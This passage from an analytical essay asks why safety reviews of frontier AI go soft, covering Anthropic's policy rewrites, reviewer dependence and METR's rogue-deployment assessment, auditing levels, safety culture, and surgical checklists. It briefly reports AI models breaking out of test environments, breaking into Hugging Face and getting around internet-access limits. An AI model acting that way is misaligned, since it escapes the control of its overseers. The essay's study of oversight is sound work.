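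Two of the four lapses support Karnofsky's argument fairly well. Finishing three days late and switching to better tasks both went against the letter of the policy but probably improved the review. The missing techniques are weaker evidence. Anthropic lengthened the interval to avoid rushed elicitation, but it did not say that haste had caused these gaps, and asking a model to reason in writing before it answers takes little work. Anthropic also judged its own compliance and then relaxed the rule it had failed to meet.

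### What version 3.0 removed and added

The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. The table compares it with the version before, using the policy text and GovAI's analysis.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, unless a competitor was reaching the same threshold without them | Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models only if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match |
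| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Safeguards above ASL-3 | Required, but barely defined | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds; at the lower one, Anthropic had to write a case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment | One threshold, based on the old upper one |
| Other risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological weapons, and sabotage by AI systems |
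| New documents | | Risk reports every three to six months, and a public roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

The old promise to pause was the best-known part of the policy, but it was never absolute. The first version allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, and the second broadened it to cover competitors with weaker safeguards. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes a more worrying explanation from Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft. Painter thought Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with its models.

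Version 3.0 added documents and did not obviously reduce the amount of reviewing, but it removed much of what a bad finding required. Karnofsky expects the reports to be more honest now that they can describe a risk without having to show that it meets a fixed standard. The roadmap replaces the threat of a pause with goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable, and the main penalty for missing one is embarrassment.

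Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then, tightening it in some places and loosening it in others. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over external review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) drops version 3.0's guarantee that all staff with regular clearance would receive the fully unredacted risk report. It also revises the threshold for automated research, which version 3.1 had already revised, and acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to define in practice.

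### A promise the company can rewrite

Critics replied online that a commitment does not bind a company that can change it whenever it becomes inconvenient. One recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as tying the company to the mast, and another wrote that people had made career decisions based on it. The critics argued that if Anthropic would pause only when its leaders still thought pausing was wise, it should have said so in the policy.

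Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the misleading impression. He denied that the company could revise the policy at any time, pointing out that he had begun pushing for this change in February 2025 and it took a year. That shows the policy was hard to change from inside, but this difficulty would not have helped anyone outside who wanted to keep the promise.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects most strongly to the lack of a gate before release. The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves deployments, but the policy no longer sets a standard that every model must meet first. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained a risk, and Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. For thezvi, the whole arrangement therefore depends on trusting the company. The same post grants that a risk report with no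 power to block anything is more likely to be honest and complete.

It also relays a more damaging objection, that if Anthropic could not trust itself to measure a model's abilities accurately when the answer might force a pause, its experiment in governing itself had already failed. Much of the support for this objection comes from Karnofsky's description of the pressure. Lowering the stakes may produce a more honest finding, but only by making the finding matter less. The company could instead have kept the stakes high and given the judgment to someone who would not lose anything from a pause.

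GovAI was rather negative at first but became more positive. It thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but it had already doubted that the company would pause. On balance, it preferred an honest statement to a promise that nobody would keep. It also worried that other developers would weaken their commitments without adding anything like the new reports. Anthropic's decision on 30 November 2026 to pause the general release of new advanced models shows that a company can still hold back after dropping a general promise to do so. But the old promise also covered training.

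Karnofsky concedes that the flexibility that lets a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing. Nothing in version 3.0 forces a risk report to be good. He relies on employees to take the work seriously and on outsiders to compare companies' reports. At a company without such employees, lighter requirements would presumably lead to less review with no benefit.

### Telling relief from weakening

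Outsiders can't easily tell whether a cut in requirements removes wasted work or weakens the review. A company can defend the cut as common sense whether the test it dropped was wasteful or inconvenient. Anthropic's reasons in 2024 and 2026 were plausible, but a company looking for an excuse could have given the same ones.

The findings of later reviews are more informative. If the old rules wasted effort, cutting them should let people test more thoroughly and find problems that earlier reviews missed, including mistakes in the company's past conclusions. Reviews should instead take less work and find less if the cut weakened them. American regulators have made comparable cuts in other fields, ending yearly ethics review for many low-risk studies and relaxing audit rules in 2007, so researchers can look for the same signs there over a longer period.

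The early signs at Anthropic are fairly good. In its August 2026 report, the company raised its rating for one category of risk from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). It also disclosed the gap in its classifiers and, as Constantin notes, downgraded its own February verdict. A company reviewing for show would prefer not to publish such findings, although the incidents had made some of them hard to avoid.

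The roadmap has also produced results. One of its goals was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty combined, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared against its recent bounties. A goal can evidently motivate work without the threat of a pause, but Anthropic chose this goal itself and judged whether it had succeeded.

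Two risk reports are too few to show a trend, and the closest documents from before the rewrite had a narrower scope, including the safeguards report of May 2025 and a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic published two weeks before version 3.0. An outside reviewer with access to internal records could get closer to an answer by checking how many hours specialists spent testing each model before and after the rewrite, and how often a later review overturned an earlier conclusion. The old requirements were a burden if the time saved went into harder tests that overturned more conclusions, but they were probably doing some good if the time went elsewhere and the reviews found less.

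## The view that dependent reviewers are the cause

If a company has too much to lose from an unwelcome finding to judge its own models fairly, it could ask outsiders to judge them. But outsiders may have their own reasons to be lenient. The company usually chooses the reviewers, often pays them, supplies most of the evidence, and can decide not to invite them back. On this view, reviews become lenient because reviewers depend on the companies they review, and this would happen even if everyone were sincere, well rested and free of pointless paperwork.

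### How dependence softens a finding

A company that chooses its own reviewer can bias the result even when every candidate is honest. Suppose five experts study the same evidence and put the chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold at 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%. If the company knows roughly how strict each expert is, it can hire the most lenient one. The public then reads a sincere estimate of 20%, although the median estimate is 50%.

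The best-known threat to reviewers' independence is financial. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Paying auditors the same fee whatever they find does not solve this, because they may still expect to lose the next contract if they write a harsh report. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. Very few companies develop frontier AI, so a firm that specialised in auditing them could hardly meet this standard, since even five clients of equal size would each provide 20% of its fees.

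A reviewer with no financial ties may still see only what the company shows them. Most outside evaluators can do little more than send a model questions and read its answers. They may correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled, while an internal version with broader permissions is much riskier. The company may also change a filter after the test. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part as if it covered the whole. This can happen even if the company hides nothing. For example, a reviewer relying on Anthropic's July 2026 scan of its transcripts would not have known about the fourth incident.

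Reviewers also need access to the next model. A nonprofit funded by donations, or a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, can do without a developer's money but still needs its cooperation, which is mostly voluntary. A reviewer under this pressure might ask for slightly stronger evidence for a criticism than for a reassurance. Each decision would be easy to defend, but together they would make the review too favourable.

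The company may also influence what happens to a finding. Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and developers can affect the timing, scope and publication of the results. Some system cards do not name the evaluators.

This applies even more to a company's own staff, who depend on it for their salaries and often own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow a review or sign off early to meet a release date.

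If dependence is the cause, reviews should be lenient from the first cycle, whereas fatigue would take time to develop. The same reviewers should also become stricter when someone other than the company under review chooses and pays them. Researchers have tested this second prediction with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### What METR agreed with four companies

The most detailed evidence from AI is an evaluator's account of its own compromises. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning they write out before answering, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private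 report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. In the public report that followed, METR judged small rogue deployments plausible.

The companies had no right to approve the public text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and, in response, made minor edits to correct details or add information. This improved on some of METR's earlier agreements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

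The companies had much more control over the evidence. They could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. The report omits several interesting details without a note. A company could also leave the project at any point before approving the release of its information, and METR would not tell anyone. The four named companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left. If companies with bad results were the most likely to leave, the report would make the industry look safer than it was, even if every sentence was accurate.

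METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected these terms and some of its later decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out weak and marginal claims is normal editing, so that admission is less damning than it sounds. Avoiding comparisons may do more harm, because Karnofsky's case for flexible policies relies on outsiders comparing companies' safety work. METR was one of the few organisations that had inside access to all four companies. It stands by its conclusions, but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

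### A proposal for auditing AI companies

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to check whether AI developers' safety and security claims are true, and to compare the developers' practices with laws, industry standards and the companies' own policies. The proposal has more than 40 authors, several of whom work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Such organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

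The audits would cover the whole company, including its internal models, computing hardware and decision-making. The four levels of assurance differ in how much the auditors have to take on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
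| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Safety cases, decision records, samples of training and testing logs, and staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | The internals of all models, training data, and major decisions as they happen | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
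| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all important computing, plus inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and ask staff how decisions are really made. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026 but did not expect the higher levels before 2027. METR's brief review of Claude Mythos 5.1 is much closer to level 1.

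Auditors would need to see some of a company's most valuable secrets. To protect these, they could work on company premises or on monitored devices, and share the most sensitive material with only part of the team. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it. This would give companies a reason to cooperate, because withholding evidence may currently have no consequences. At the highest levels, auditors would also look for things the company had not disclosed. They could check whether its use of computing power matches the models it has disclosed, randomly sample its logs, and offer rewards to whistleblowers.

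Other safeguards address the auditor's independence. Lead auditors would be barred from owning shares directly in the company, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing firms and the companies they audit. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, but its comments would go on record. An oversight body, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American listed companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

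The proposal is weakest on payment. Its requirement that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit applies only at level 3 and above, and those levels are not yet practical. At the levels companies can use now, they could still choose and pay their auditors. The proposal discusses payment by insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry-wide levy, but recommends none of them, citing too little evidence. It calls for progress on this by the end of 2026.

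Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. However, some are trying to exclude AI harms from their policies. The paper also predicts that insurance will work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Risk reports mostly cover the risks of frontier development, so insurers may have little interest in paying for reviews of them.

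### Anthropic's rules and its trust

Under Anthropic's policy, formal external reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous abilities and should understand how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in that organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also cannot have a relative, partner or housemate at the company. The policy is stricter on shareholdings than the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which would let auditors other than the lead own shares if they disclosed them.

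The rule on other kinds of dependence is looser. Anthropic wants reviewers with good reasons to be candid, and gives as an example of whom to avoid teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A team that got 90% of its income from them would not clearly fit this description. The policy does not specify who pays reviewers, and Anthropic can propose someone else after a critical review.

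The rules on evidence and publication are better. Reviewers see everything in the risk report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable, and may publish anything that is not confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review.

Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers. It can also request a review of all or part of a risk report, and it receives regular briefings. The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, according to the company, and the trust appoints its own new members. People who would not profit from a lenient review can therefore block a reviewer they consider too friendly.

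The trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report when thezvi wrote about it, and thezvi urged it to request one next time. METR reviewed two sections that autumn, but Anthropic can arrange reviews without a request from the trust, so METR's review is not evidence that the trust used its power to request one. The trust may also ask for a private review, which outsiders might never hear about.

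The trust's powers could matter more for the next report. A review is mandatory under two conditions. One is a decision that the public version leaves out too much, which the trust is one of several parties able to make. The other is that the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research. Anthropic could argue that this second condition does not apply yet, because its November announcement was about the company rather than any one model. The trust could settle this by requesting a review.

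It is uncertain how independent the trust itself is. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. That criticism predates the trust's new powers and Anthropic's filing to list its shares, so it may be out of date. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, describes the trust as controlling Anthropic's board, but expects the planned listing to put this structure under increasing pressure.

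### Objections to the view

Dependent reviewers sometimes publish harsh findings. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR published both its original review and an update that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix explaining the differences, so readers can see how the company's response affected the review. Anthropic continued to work with METR afterwards, so reviewers do not always lose access when they criticize a company.

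This is evidence against the idea that dependent reviewers approve whatever they see. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that they drop borderline criticisms, because outsiders cannot count unpublished criticisms. METR also has a reputation to protect, and a less well-known evaluator might not take the same risk.

Another objection is that strict independence would exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people specialise full-time in outside safety assessments of frontier AI. At the time, METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in the companies. The proposal would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor, and would train academics to join audits. These compromises seem sensible, since a reviewer with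 no ties and little expertise could easily miss more than an expert with ties to the company would.

Independence may also reduce access. METR saw more non-public information in its four-company project than in earlier evaluations, partly because of the same relationships that made it cautious. A company is unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model's raw reasoning to a reviewer it considers hostile. As long as reviews are voluntary, a more independent reviewer may have to judge from less evidence.

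A law requiring companies to admit auditors would reduce this conflict. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight, because they doubt that governments could hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the auditing themselves. Even then, the company would know far more about its models than the auditor and could influence where the auditor looked.

Finally, independent auditors can tick boxes too, a risk the proposal itself describes. If the standards are too rigid, auditors may follow them and miss the real dangers, particularly if the standards take years to update while models change within months. If the standards are too loose, companies can look for an auditor who interprets them generously. Auditors may also avoid the riskiest companies for fear of being sued over a damaging report.

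An independent reviewer would not fix Anthropic's yearly procedural check, for example, because even a firm with no ties to the AI industry and no hope of further work would only check whether Anthropic had followed the steps in its policy.

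## The view that safety culture matters more than procedure

An independent reviewer who merely follows the steps can produce a review as empty as one by a reviewer who isn't independent. Some people conclude that procedures matter less than safety culture, the shared habits and attitudes that shape what people do when they find a problem. The term spread after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, when advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency used it to explain what had gone wrong at the plant.

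Suppose two AI companies use the same form, which asks whether monitoring ran throughout a test, and an engineer at each company discovers a two-hour gap. At one company, the last person to report a gap was thanked and given an extra week to repeat the test, so the engineer reports it. At the other, the last person was blamed for a late launch, so the engineer decides that two hours hardly count and writes "yes". A stricter form would probably not change either answer.

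### A resignation at OpenAI

David Robinson made this kind of argument about OpenAI in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). That averages at least one launch every three and a half months.

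Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but he thought that a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" could not take enough care. OpenAI releases its systems, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response, which it calls iterative deployment. Robinson called this trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that it "guarantees periodic failures". He warned that the failures get bigger as models become more capable.

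Robinson also wrote that he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or controlling risk in the financial system, according to a Chinese account of the essay, 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He wanted AI companies to learn from such industries by planning slowly and building in layers of backup, so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster.

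OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It said it was also tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). The release it had cancelled that same week, after the model failed safety tests, was a good example of holding back. But most of the reply listed safeguards, while Robinson's complaint was about haste and missing expertise.

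Other insiders have described similar pressure. Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments, two employees emailed top executives to say the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, but the emails suggest that at least some staff were more worried than the decision-makers.

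The complaint is also older than the current framework. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety culture had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI published a new version of its framework the following year, and a person who helped write it then resigned over the culture. If both men are right, rewriting the procedure did not solve the problem.

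Robinson's criticism is somewhat more credible because a person who spent years writing safety documents has little to gain from saying they are not enough. People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees, and some readers wanted him to disclose how much OpenAI stock he owned, but his finances have little bearing on whether he was right.

### Four routines from nuclear power and aviation

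Nuclear plants and airlines have routines that make it easier to act on a safety concern, rather than relying on people's care for safety alone.

Stop-work authority lets the people doing a job halt it without asking permission. Reactor operators can shut down a reactor they believe is unsafe. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing and go around again if the aircraft is not at the right speed and position by a set height. An equivalent at an AI company would let the engineer watching a test end it, even if this delayed a launch.

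Even in aviation, this authority often goes unused. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, found that pilots abandoned the landing and went around in only about 3% of the cases where the rules called for it. Nearly all the other landings ended safely, so the crews probably came to think the rule was too cautious. The space shuttle engineers whom Diane Vaughan studied drew a similar conclusion from each safe return.

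No-blame reporting encourages people to admit mistakes before anyone gets hurt. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people aboard. A crew from another airline had narrowly escaped the same accident six weeks earlier, but the warning had not spread beyond their company. The American aviation regulator then set up a national reporting system and had NASA run it, because pilots were more likely to confide in an agency that could not punish them. NASA removes the names from the reports. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

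Nuclear operators also inspect each other. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends inspection teams that include staff from other plants. The teams read records and also watch people work, so they can see whether a crew follows its procedures. The institute keeps its reports confidential but grades each plant, and a bad grade can embarrass the plant's chief executive in front of the industry and raise the plant's insurance costs. The inspectors know the work well and have a selfish reason to be strict, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all plants.

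Pilots and reactor operators also rehearse emergencies regularly in simulators, and American nuclear plants hold a full emergency exercise at least every two years. A rehearsal can show that a safeguard fails in practice. 爱范儿's account of the essay includes an incident in which an OpenAI model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. A drill might have revealed this fault beforehand.

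But these industries also learned by trial and error, adopting much of this only after people died or a reactor partly melted. OpenAI could argue that it is learning in the same way, from failures that have so far been much less harmful. Robinson answers that a sufficiently capable model might not leave anyone a chance to learn from the mistake. The disagreement depends largely on how bad the next failure could be, which safety reviews are meant to assess.

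### The habits behind the routines

The organisational psychologists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe tried to explain why some organisations can do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. Their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) draws on research into aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, which researchers call high-reliability organisations. Weick and Sutcliffe identified five habits that these organisations share:

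- They treat small failures as signs that something larger may be wrong.
- They distrust simple explanations.
- They pay close attention to what is happening on the front line.
- They prepare to recover from errors that they could not prevent.
- In a crisis, they let the person who knows most decide, whatever that person's rank.

In one example, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent all airborne planes to bases on land until they found the tool. The next day, the seaman received a commendation at a formal ceremony.

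This is probably the best illustration of the culture view. A rule requiring sailors to report lost tools is easy to write, but a sailor who expects punishment will be tempted to keep quiet. The ceremony showed everyone on board that they could safely follow the rule, even when the mistake was their own and the delay was expensive. Similarly, part of the benefit of a surgical checklist may come from getting the team to talk to each other.

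The culture view also explains cases that the other views don't easily explain. A company can have independent reviewers, short forms and a sincere wish to be safe, and still miss a warning because a junior employee doesn't want to annoy a manager by raising it. Conversely, people who are worried about a model will often check more than the form requires.

The evidence for the five habits is weaker than the examples suggest. Researchers mostly studied organisations that seemed to have few accidents and looked for what they had in common, but organisations that later failed might have had the same habits. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined how the American military controlled its nuclear weapons. The military had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, so it looked highly reliable, but Sagan found a series of close calls that officials had played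 down or treated as proof that the system worked.

These habits may also be harder for AI developers to learn than for a carrier crew, which launches and lands planes every day and quickly sees its mistakes.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe. This danger had been present in the aircraft's design for decades.

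The RAF had a long tradition of flight safety, with detailed rules on airworthiness and established ways to report incidents. The Nimrod also had a recent safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. People working on it could have found the danger, but Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

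According to the review, BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and presented the work to the ministry as finished without making this clear. QinetiQ endorsed the work without checking it properly. Most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

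This assumption is awkward for the culture view, because a strong reputation for safety can make a careful review seem unnecessary.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless blamed the culture. His review, subtitled *A Failure of Leadership, Culture and Priorities*, describes how years of cuts and reorganisation had shifted the ministry's attention from airworthiness to budgets. On this account, the RAF's safety culture had decayed before anyone wrote the safety case. If so, the ministry did not recognise the decay until after the fire.

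The other views could explain the case too, so readers could find support in the review for whichever view they already held. The adviser had a client to keep happy, as the dependence view would predict. Haddon-Cave also thought safety cases in general had become too long and bureaucratic, and wanted shorter ones that the people operating the equipment could understand.

### Measuring culture before an accident

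If investigators assess a company's culture only after a failure, they can blame any failure on culture. In a large organisation they can usually find an ignored warning, and they conclude from it that the culture was bad. If the same company had avoided the accident, they might have called the warning a sign of healthy debate. To test the view, researchers have to measure the culture first and then see whether accidents follow.

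Researchers usually measure safety culture with questionnaires about safety climate, which is how employees perceive their organisation's commitment to safety. Employees are typically asked questions such as whether managers act quickly when someone reports a hazard. Workplaces with better scores tend to have fewer injuries, but it is unclear which causes which. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, pooled earlier studies and found that past injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. People who have seen a colleague get hurt naturally think less of their employer's commitment to safety.

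Rare disasters are even harder to predict. In a survey of staff at nearly all American nuclear plants, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) found that better safety culture scores correlated with better performance on several measures. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for such a comparison, so the researchers had to use lesser signs of trouble. A questionnaire that predicts minor problems may not predict a meltdown, or the loss of control over an AI model.

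Survey results can also be mixed. In March 2010, Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects ships and offshore equipment, surveyed the crew of the oil rig Deepwater Horizon. It judged the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management, but only about half of the workers it interviewed felt they could report a risky situation without reprisal. The rig exploded the following month, killing 11 people. A manager reading the report in March could have been reassured by its favorable findings, even though the fear of reprisal now looks like an obvious warning.

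Records of what people did may be more useful for judging safety culture than their opinions. An AI company could track how often staff stopped a test, how long managers took to answer a warning, and whether people who raised concerns were later promoted or left. These figures would also need careful interpretation, since a year without stopped tests could mean that the tests went well or that nobody dared to stop one.

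### When staff do not know the rules

Safety culture can depend on written procedure. NASA's reporting system relies on pilots' trust, and they trust it partly because a written rule specifies when they can avoid a penalty.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 shows what can happen when employees are unsure of such a rule. The company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information, but its statement did not describe the information. The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, disputed the accusation in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, saying they had kept within the company's norms as they understood them. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, when, according to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its internal policies.

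One incident is especially relevant to no-blame reporting. According to the letter, Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and she accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported to the executive within minutes. In American aviation, promptly reporting an honest mistake would usually protect a person from a penalty. The public does not know how much this incident counted in OpenAI's decision, and the letter gives only one side. But an employee who reads it could reasonably hesitate before reporting a similar mistake.

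The letter also suggests that OpenAI's culture was not simply bad, since Korbak and colleagues wrote that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the researchers' dismissal. This is compatible with the emails The New York Times described, because a company can let people speak freely and still ignore them. The researchers wanted OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would require a written procedure rather than goodwill.

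## Whether completing a checklist changes outcomes: hospitals

Surgery is a good place to test how much a written procedure can do, because hospitals around the world introduced much the same checklist within a few years and researchers can count patient deaths. The surgical team goes through the World Health Organization (WHO) checklist before the anaesthetic (the sign-in), before the first cut (the time-out) and before the patient leaves the room (the sign-out). Some items are technical, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Others mainly get people to talk, such as the item that asks everyone to give their name and role.

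Studies disagree about whether the checklist saves lives, partly because some of the hospitals that reported using it may not really have done so.

### Eight hospitals and one province

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared 3,733 surgical patients treated before eight hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The hospitals were in places as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with any major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

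The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist. Each hospital had a local leader who wanted the project to succeed, and the researchers began collecting results in the first week of use, when enthusiasm was probably highest. People also tend to work more carefully when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The death rate nearly halved, but the difference was fewer than 30 deaths.

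Results from individual hospitals make it hard to say why patients did better. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96% after the hospital introduced the checklist, which plausibly explains why surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. But at a hospital in a rich country, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though teams performed all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. The extra conversation may have helped, as people who stress safety culture would expect. However, the researchers could not measure how often teams held their briefings, and something unrelated to the checklist may have improved at the same time.

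Ontario provided a much larger test. In July 2010, the province began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, performed in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The rate of death within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

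The checklist may still have had some effect, since the results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the small difference in deaths was real, there were about 60 fewer deaths across the province in three months, which would be well worth a few minutes per operation. But the results rule out an effect nearly as large as the one Haynes and colleagues reported, at least for the checklist as Ontario introduced it.

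The Ontario study also compared outcomes before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, so other changes could have hidden a benefit or produced a false one. Its complication figures came from administrative records, which are less reliable than having a researcher follow each patient. Many of the operations carried little risk, since about 60% of patients did not stay in hospital and a fifth had eye surgery. But even among emergency patients, the fall in the death rate from 4.51% to 4.12% could have been due to chance.

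Supporters of the checklist had another explanation for Ontario's results, which was that teams may only have been filling in the form. The results would then show the effect of the paperwork rather than of the checklist. Ontario's hospitals had reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations since June 2010, but The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reported that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such near-perfect figures. Poor preparation cannot be the whole explanation, because 97 of the 101 hospitals had some kind of training or special programme, although the province did not require formal team training.

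Urbach and colleagues suggested that earlier studies had exaggerated the benefit of checklists. In their data, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting a checklist and three had significantly more. If each hospital had studied itself and only those with good results had published, readers would have seen only the six improvements.

### Norway and South Carolina

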